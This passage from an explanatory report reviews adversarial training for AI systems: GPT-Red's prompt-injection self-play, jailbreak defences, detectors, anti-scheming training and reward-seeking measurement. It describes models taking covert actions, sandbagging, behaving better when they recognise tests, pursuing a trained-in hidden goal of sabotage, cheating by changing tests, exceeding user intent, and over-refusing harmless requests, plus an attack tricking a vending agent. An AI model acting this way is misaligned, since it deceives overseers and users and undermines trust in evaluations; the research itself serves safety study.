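The ADV-0 paper proves a lower bound on performance in real traffic, assuming that real traffic stays close enough to the traffic model. The bound subtracts a penalty of

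$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

from performance in the adversarial traffic. $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible long-run reward, KL measures how far the attacks depart from the traffic model, and γ determines how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the penalty exceeds $V_{\max}$ once KL passes about 0.00005. The bound is therefore unlikely to guarantee anything useful in practice.

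Researchers can also compare simulated traffic with records of real traffic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built a simulator from recorded vehicle movements, aiming to accurately reproduce the whole distribution of dangerous events, not just individual ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared generated crashes with real ones by crash type, drivers' reaction times and how hard they braked. Its method, CrashSim, came closer to the real mix of 16 crash types than the other methods tested.

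A match of this kind supports using the simulator, but it concerns how human drivers crash. Driving software may fail in situations that people handle easily, for example by mistaking an odd reflection for an obstacle. A more direct check would be to simulate a version of the software that had already driven millions of miles on public roads, using the same roads, and compare its simulated and real crash rates. To check the simulator's estimate of how much retraining helped, developers would have to do this for the versions before and after retraining, because a simulator could get one version's crash rate right and still give a wrong estimate of the improvement.

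## Large language models trained on red-team attacks

Developers also retrain large language models on simulated attacks. In the largest published example, OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red, its automated red-teamer, to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. OpenAI used about as much computation for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red mainly attacks by prompt injection, which gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user wants harmful help and tries to get past the model's training to refuse.

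### An attacker and defenders that train together

OpenAI used self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn from the same contests. Each round has six steps:

1. The training program picks a defender, a task such as searching a user's files, and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing data.
2. It picks one place where the attacker may insert text, for example a single search result.
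3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final attack.
4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn no reward.
5. The defender meets the final attack partway through its task and carries on.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Both models then update.

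The defender has to finish the task because a model that stopped work at anything suspicious would be safe but useless.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker became good at breaking the defender it had trained against but did worse against others.

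In a replica of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, OpenAI found that the finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. After practising on a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red also made the real agent cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

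### Three kinds of attacker compared

The controlled evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which OpenAI trained a small GPT-5-series model to defend against each of three attackers. The first was a fixed language model prompted to write attacks. The second was also fixed but could test drafts on the defender before submitting one. The third learned through self-play. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fastest and ended highest when it trained against the attacker that learned.

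This matches the 20-round experiment with human writers, where attacks on a regularly updated model made the best training data.

All three defenders trained on attacks, however, so the experiment doesn't show how much adversarial training helps compared with none. It measured average robustness to direct prompt injection, and most of OpenAI's tests for this use attacks collected from other trained attackers. Only one of the six tests, TensorTrust, comes from an outside project, an online game in which people attack each other's defences. The tests therefore somewhat favour a defender that has trained against a learning attacker. Updating the attacker also takes computation that a fixed attacker doesn't need.

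### GPT-5.6 on attacks kept out of training

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. OpenAI sorted one set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each kind of work, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. The table shows how much each test differs from the training data.

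| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% | GPT-Red | Familiar |
| Held-out datasets | Same range | Automated red-teaming | New tasks of a familiar kind |
| Agentic coding | Same range | Automated red-teaming | Unseen domain |
| Replica of the 2025 competition | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | GPT-Red, adapting to GPT-5.6 | New |
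| Recorded attacks from that competition | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error | People | New |
| One class of direct injection | Resisted 95.9% | An earlier trained attacker | Familiar kind of task |

Agentic coding changes the type of work the most. The recorded human attacks differ most in who wrote them, but they are a fixed set written for earlier models. The attacker in the replica could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had already trained against its methods. The GPT-Red paper doesn't include the harder test of giving new human attackers time to find weaknesses in GPT-5.6 itself.

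TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the exact rates from OpenAI's August update. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol (the largest GPT-5.6 model), 3.32% against the cheaper Terra, and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Direct attacks succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts against Sol. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability that an attacker would break into a real product.

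### Why comparing product generations is weaker evidence

The most dramatic improvement is against the class of direct injection in the last row of the table, where GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But OpenAI changed much else between the two releases, so the improvement can't be credited to GPT-Red alone. The choice of test also exaggerates the gain. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, and a newer model will usually look good on a test built from an older model's known weakness.

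The models in between are not clean controls either, because OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's predecessors to train them. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. The discrepancy matters when interpreting the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), where 1 means the model resisted every attack. Connectors link a model to services such as email and calendars, and function calling lets it use a developer's software.

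| Indirect injection through | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | – | 0.910 |

Most of the improvement on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. An early automated red-teamer may have contributed to it if the paper's date is right, but not if the announcement's date is right.

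Two other results suggest that the later gains were not just a side effect of more capable models. Terra scored 0.946 on search and function calling, higher than the more capable Sol, and Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. If general progress had made GPT-5.6 harder to manipulate, one might expect its resistance to jailbreaks to have risen too. Targeted training is a better explanation, since GPT-Red had practised less on jailbreaks and on the multi-message attacks used in the jailbreak test.

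The same result means the benefit didn't visibly extend to a related kind of attack. OpenAI calls its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive", but its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to the models, again found the updated models comparable to their predecessors on this test.

### The same model with and without attacks

Earlier defences often overfitted to known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 of them by adapting their attacks to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success.

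Before GPT-Red, OpenAI had compared the same starting model with and without adversarial training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to keep simple rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, while an attacker tried to make the model break those rules. The attacker was fixed but could test its drafts on the model, like the second attacker in the GPT-Red experiment. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

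They then paid 127 people to attack both versions. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers could revise their attempts as they went.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| With adversarial training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| With adversarial training and a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

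The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% is too large to be chance and is the strongest evidence here that adversarial training helps against new, adaptive attackers, although the task types were familiar from training. The monitor, a second check on the model's answers, may have helped further, but with this many tasks the drop from 11.7% to 7.1% could be chance.

The experiment also shows why a low success rate per attempt can mislead. Only 0.4% of attempts against the adversarially trained model succeeded, but persistent people broke it on more than one in nine tasks. An automated attacker that trained against the finished model also became steadily more successful. The low per-attempt rates for GPT-5.6 could mislead in the same way.

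Gains on unfamiliar tests were uneven. In conversations from outside the training tasks, robustness rose from 84% to 95% when a user's instructions conflicted with the system's, but stayed at 86% when a developer's did. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own test, but only from 88% to 91% on the outside test CyberSecEval 2. The baseline model didn't receive an equal amount of extra training without attacks, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training alone.

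### Two studies from outside OpenAI

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public parameters. They trained an attacker without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained the defender on the attacks it discovered. They tested the defender with five families of jailbreak absent from its training, scoring each answer as follows:

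$$\mathrm{SR} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

Here *r* is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, while *c* and *s* rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and a fully convincing, specific and harmful answer scores 1.

The average score for attack success fell by 43.2%. It fell most for three families of attacks that use automated search or persuasion. A fourth family, which adapts over several turns, lost only 20% to 28% of its effect. Requests translated into less common languages became more successful on one of the two test collections, where their score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. In a separate test, old handwritten role-play jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time.

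Markasserithodi and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical defender on one fixed family of attacks, and it didn't generalise in the same way. Both defenders had extra training, so the benefit must have come partly from the attacks themselves.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small public model, together with an attacker. They compared the trained model with the original on four standard sets of harmful requests. The first four columns of figures give attack success rates, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of harmless requests, designed to resemble harmful ones, that the model answered.

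| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| Trained against a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

"7B" and "14B" are the attackers' sizes in billions of parameters. The larger attacker produced the more robust defender on every set, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that better attackers are more useful to train against. However, repeated runs on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so part of the difference between the two attackers may be due to chance.

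Training helped least on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is because their attacker had come to produce only a few kinds of attack. OpenAI reduced this problem by using many defenders. Bullwinkel's team tried two ways to keep the attacker's wording varied, but neither solved it.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, which blames weak transfer on small, fixed training sets, uses a second model to generate more varied requests for training. It proves that:

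$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

The two *R*s are the defender's average worst-case loss on real and generated requests, *M* is the largest possible size of that loss, and ε measures how much the generated requests differ from real ones. If the generator imitates real requests closely, a defender that does well on generated requests will also do well on real ones. But calculating ε requires knowing the true distribution of requests, so the bound is a reason to use the method but can't be used to certify a particular model.

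### Refused requests and lost ability

The easiest way for a model to resist attacks is to refuse more often, which looks like an improvement if a study measures only attack success. The training set in the IH-Challenge experiment included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost reward for refusing them. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

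Even with those examples, adversarial training made the model slightly worse on some measures. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the model's answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time instead of 71%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The side effects in the two outside studies were different. The Microsoft defender kept its general knowledge, scoring 73.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 73.5% before training. But after training against the larger attacker, it refused 11.2% of the harmless requests in the table above, up from 0.8%. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, it answered 93.6%, down from 95.6%. A developer using only XSTest would have missed most of the increase in refusals. An earlier method, AdvGame, limited DAN attacks to a 10.3% success rate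 on the same base model, but the resulting model answered only 81.2% of XSTest's requests.

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca collection, but its training had included requests from the same collection. By the earlier rule for tests without failures, its true refusal rate on similar requests could still be about 3%. It refused more harmless requests involving fiction and role-play. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, a serious loss for a product.

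OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that the company tested for needless refusals, but it gives no figures for either in its account of GPT-Red. The reward for finishing the task should discourage refusals. Without figures, though, nobody outside the company can compare any loss of ability or increase in needless refusals with that in the smaller models.

### Ordinary use and confidence

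None of these training studies reports calibration, so we can't tell from them whether a model trained on attacks gives more accurate probabilities. They also don't test whether such training helps with unfamiliar but harmless material. They do test whether it harms general ability, and those scores mostly stayed the same or fell slightly.

The closest evidence for GPT-5.6 comes from a simulation of ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and counted the answers that broke OpenAI's content rules. The overall rate was about the same as for GPT-5.5. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The simulation tests familiar use more than a shift in use, and it again compares product generations.

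In coding evaluations, GPT-5.6 was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, for example by taking actions nobody had requested, though this was rare. Evidently, a model can ignore a stranger's instructions and still go beyond what its user asked for.

OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model for everyday chats. The comparison does not separate the effect of attack training from other changes, and a model that makes fewer errors is not necessarily better calibrated.

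### Attack detectors on unfamiliar text

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a detector in front of it to block suspected attacks. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. Their tests included ordinary material from new sources. One of their measures was F1, which here combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

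One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data from its own source, but it blocked about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts that the researchers took from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the detector would probably block a smaller share of harmless prompts in normal use.

The researchers tried to reduce false alarms by also training the model on harmless prompts that resembled attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts written in the same way, but remained common on prompts from public collections. Adding more of the same examples didn't help. The researchers didn't try adding examples from the public collections, which might have worked better.

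Changing the threshold wasn't enough either. For the three detectors they trained themselves, no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the outside harmless prompts. The best threshold on validation data also varied from 0.01 to 0.904 among copies of one detector that differed only in their random seed. One copy could therefore block a prompt at a score that would mean "almost certainly safe" from another, so a developer can't reuse a threshold after retraining.

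Detectors failed in different ways when the subject of the text changed. One caught nearly all attacks in most kinds of text but only 43.5% of those in computer code. Another, a simple model based on word frequencies, still caught attacks in legal text but blocked 25.2% of the harmless legal prompts. Shire and Kim used a fixed set of attacks, so an opponent who adapted to a detector would probably get more attacks past it.

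## Training against deception, and models that recognise a test

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train models to resist attackers, but a language model can also deceive people when nobody is attacking it. For example, it may tell a user that it has repaired a program when it hasn't. Developers can retrain a model on such failures, but a fall in deception during tests is harder to interpret than a fall in successful attacks. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

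### Training on one kind of covert action

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describe a joint attempt to train deception out of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, as a stand-in for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend.

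Deliberative alignment teaches a model a short list of written rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Another requires the model to refuse and raise the problem openly if it can't follow the rules. The training situations all tempted the model to break a rule secretly, which is only one kind of covert action.

The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, which different researchers had built independently using different methods. Together they included more than 180 test situations. The evaluations covered sabotage, cheating on a task's scoring, and sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. The settings ranged from software engineering to corporate offices and strategic games. In the table, "mentions a test" is the share of responses in which the model's reasoning referred to an evaluation.

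| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions a test before | Mentions a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

After training, both models took covert actions about 30 times less often in tests of kinds of deception and settings that the training hadn't covered, which is strong evidence of transfer. By comparison, practice against prompt injection didn't visibly help GPT-5.6 resist jailbreaks. The deception training may have transferred partly because its rules were general, since OpenAI found that the trained models also quoted and applied them in unfamiliar situations.

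Some of the remaining failures were serious. Sometimes the model never considered the rules, and sometimes it considered them but acted covertly anyway. Very rarely, it made up principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

The improvement was much smaller on material closer to real use. OpenAI has an internal test based on conversations like those its users have, including ones where a model might falsely claim to have finished a task. Training reduced deception on this test by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The company measures deception differently here, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. False claims of success may be harder to train away than secret rule-breaking. Evaluation awareness is another possible cause, because a model may behave better in artificial scenarios if it can tell they are tests.

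### How much evaluation awareness could explain

o3 did sometimes behave well for this reason. In one evaluation, the researchers asked it to grade a record of its own sandbagging, and told it that discovery would prevent the model's release. Sometimes o3 graded the record honestly only because it had worked out, correctly, that the whole situation was a test.

The researchers edited o3's reasoning to find out whether thoughts about being tested affect behaviour more generally. Covert actions became more common when they removed these thoughts and less common when they inserted them. Evaluation awareness therefore causes some of the good behaviour, and it rose during the training meant to make the models honest.

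The figures in the table limit how much of the improvement *stated* awareness can explain. If every response in which o3 mentioned a test after training would otherwise have been a covert action, its rate of covert actions would have been 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the rate would have been 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Even on this extreme assumption, about two thirds of o3's improvement and one third of o4-mini's must have had another cause, provided both averages weight the evaluations similarly.

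That other cause could still be awareness that the model never writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement Anthropic made while training Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that read the model's internal signals found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even where it hadn't mentioned one. This was a different model in a different situation, so the 5% can't be added to the figures for o3, but the result means that written reasoning gives an incomplete count of awareness.

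Evaluation awareness can also rise without training against deception. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model that OpenAI trained only for capability in an experimental run. The share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The models in the study often guessed a test's purpose wrongly, so they couldn't yet use this awareness reliably. If later models guess better, good test scores will become weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use, even for models that weren't trained on the tests.

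### A hidden goal, and later training

The researchers also tried the method on a model they had deliberately made worse. They trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called GPT-5 for realism, though they never gave o4-mini access to the real GPT-5. This training made the model much more likely to act covertly, even in situations unrelated to that goal.

Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the sabotage, but further red-teaming found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue its hidden goal. A developer who had stopped after the first round of tests would have overestimated how well the training had worked. The experiment was also easier than the case that worries safety researchers most, because nobody had trained the model to resist correction. A model that recognised it was in training might behave well only until the training ended.

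Developers often keep training a model after repairing it. To test whether the repair would last, the researchers gave the repaired o4-mini more training in general abilities such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The rate had been 8.7% before the repair, so about 94% of the reduction remained. However, the model began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. A developer would therefore need to repeat the tests on the final version, as with any other retraining.

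### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, returned to the capability run in which evaluation awareness had risen tenfold. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's attempts to determine its rewards. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

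Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model and an honest one act alike. The two differ only when the model believes that the grader and the developer disagree. Telling a model about such a disagreement in the prompt doesn't work well, because it may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training:

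1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a grader with one preference and another authority with the opposite preference.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They compared how often each copy behaved in the way in question.

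They call this contrastive synthetic document finetuning. The documents say only what each authority prefers and never show a model acting on it, so the model can't simply imitate the behaviour. The result is a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for},\ \text{other against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against},\ \text{other for})$$

*R* is the rate of the behaviour, and logit *R* is its log-odds, the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make rare and common behaviours comparable.

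The researchers first used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of the model from different stages of the run on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the run, whether the other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap between how often the model sided with each changed little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general.

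They then tested whether the model would stay honest when honesty meant failing its task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader favoured.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
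|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A developer who tested the late version while it believed that graders reward honesty would see it keep its promise 91% of the time. A model from the same training run, with a different belief about the grader, nearly always broke its promise. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

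### How reliable the measurement is

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority in most tests. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

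The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. That run included no safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

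The new result could mean that Olmo 3 isn't reward-seeking, in which case reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs strongly enough to affect its work. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous.

### Why more varied training may not help

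When a model relies on a misleading clue, such as the meadow behind a cow, developers usually add training examples in which the clue fails. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking. Here the misleading clue is the grader's judgement, which also decides what training reinforces. A competent reward-seeking model scores as well as an honest one when the grader is right, and better when the grader is wrong. Adding more situations doesn't change this as long as a grader scores them all.

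In the anti-scheming study, the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. This would make sense if the model had partly learned which answers graders wanted in those situations.

More variety might even make reward-seeking more likely. A simple mathematical model in the essay *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. Suppose a model reasons about its reward in a share *p* of its attempts. These attempts earn an average reward *s*, and the others, which rely on skills specific to the task, earn ℓ:

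$$\text{expected reward} = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

If training follows the slope of this expression, the pressure on the log-odds of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − ℓ). With an advantage (*s* − ℓ) of 0.3, the pressure is about 0.0003 when the model thinks about reward in one attempt in 1,000, and 0.027 when it does so in one in ten. Reward-seeking therefore grows slowly at first and speeds up as it becomes more common. But the pressure disappears if the model learns the task itself well enough for ℓ to reach *s*.

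The outcome depends on which happens first. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over more kinds of task, the model gets less practice at each one, so ℓ rises more slowly. Thinking about the grader is useful in every task, so the model can keep improving at it. In the essay's calculations, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it started out very rare. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency required multiplying the number of environments by roughly the same factor.

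This suggests a drawback to turning every stress-test failure into another graded exercise. The developer gets a longer list of situations in which the model behaves well, but perhaps also a model that is better at working out what graders want. The argument assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward than task-specific skill at the start, and that it carries over between environments at least as well. The essay treats the link as a hypothesis and describes some of its own assumptions as unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues intend such measurements as a shared basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

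### Ten known failures in small models

Variety also favours good strategies that work everywhere, such as checking arithmetic or telling the user when something has gone wrong. If practising honest work in one environment improves honest work in others, ℓ rises faster and the advantage of reward-seeking shrinks. There is direct evidence that varied tests help a repair generalise.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and built on one another's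 results.

The agents tried to improve three to five tests of the same failure at once. For jailbreaks, one test added a string of text to the harmful request, another used role-play, and the third reworded the request. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

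A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would therefore get 0.5. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest tests. For example, a method that scored 0.6, 0.6 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

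For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The researchers selected one leading method per failure for further checks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models with these methods applied did better than the original model for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. A developer who finds a failure would therefore do well to test it in several forms before trying to repair it.

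Search on this scale can also produce high scores by luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers excluded the cheating attempts, but the top score among roughly 150 honest attempts still overstates a method's quality, just as the best result from many random seeds would. The held-out tests and the simulated conversations are therefore more important.

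*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports similar generalisation from reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI had rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found improvements on a broad range of tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated this with public data on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and found that the model improved in subject areas kept out of training. They got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their data weren't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

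These results make it likely that variety produces real generalisation across tests, but they don't rule out reward-seeking. A model that has become better at guessing what graders want would also do well on a held-out test if it guessed correctly there. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one group of models on many kinds of stress test and another on a few, using the same amount of computation, and apply the contrastive method to both. If variety mainly improved honesty, the first group's behaviour should depend less on its beliefs about the grader than the second group's does.

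In the meantime, developers can check for evaluation awareness when they choose a repair. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair all ten failures at once in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests. With about 2,400 training examples, the best method reached an alignment score of 65% in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. The researchers didn't test whether the gains in any of these models would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that partly undid the repair of o4-mini.

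One of the ten failures was concealing uncertainty, in which a model answers confidently instead of signalling its uncertainty. The best method reduced this failure in Olmo-3-7B, including on the held-out test. This is a step towards more honest confidence, but a model can learn to express uncertainty more often without its stated probabilities becoming more accurate.

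## Language models: confidence after post-training and under pressure

An image classifier attaches a probability to every answer, but a chat model normally produces only text. To check a chat model's calibration, researchers first have to choose among several methods of obtaining a probability. The same model can look well calibrated under one method and badly calibrated under another.

### Reading a model's confidence

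A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and treat the highest as the model's confidence. This works less well for free text, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer but each gets only part of the probability. A variant called P(True) avoids the problem by showing the model a complete answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the token "true".

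A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a phrase such as "somewhat high". This is often the only option with commercial models, which may not provide their token probabilities. But the model generates these statements as text, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models may imitate the way people express certainty, which would make them overconfident.

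A third method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, group answers that mean the same thing and use each group's share as the confidence. If seven out of ten answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. A model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, so this method would give that answer 100% confidence. Agreement can also depend on the wording of the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording than the version without chat training.

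For models that reason before answering, what a confidence figure should measure also depends on when the model gives it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that confidence before reasoning should be the chance of solving the problem, while confidence afterwards should be the chance that this particular answer is right. A model that solves a problem in six attempts out of ten should report 60% beforehand, then a higher figure if its solution is sound and a lower one if it is doubtful. The two figures can therefore differ even if both are perfectly calibrated.

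The gaps between methods can be large. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the confidence of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in each of the four options for questions from MMLU. The calibration error was 23% with P(True), 44% with phrases and 51% with percentages. Only one option in four is right, so if the model was overconfident throughout, an error of 51% means that it gave the options an average of about 76%. It evidently gave high percentages to many options that it would not have chosen.

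### Before and after post-training

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU before post-training, but much less closely afterward. Yet post-training made GPT-4 much more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. A model can therefore learn to avoid mistakes while becoming worse at estimating how likely they are.

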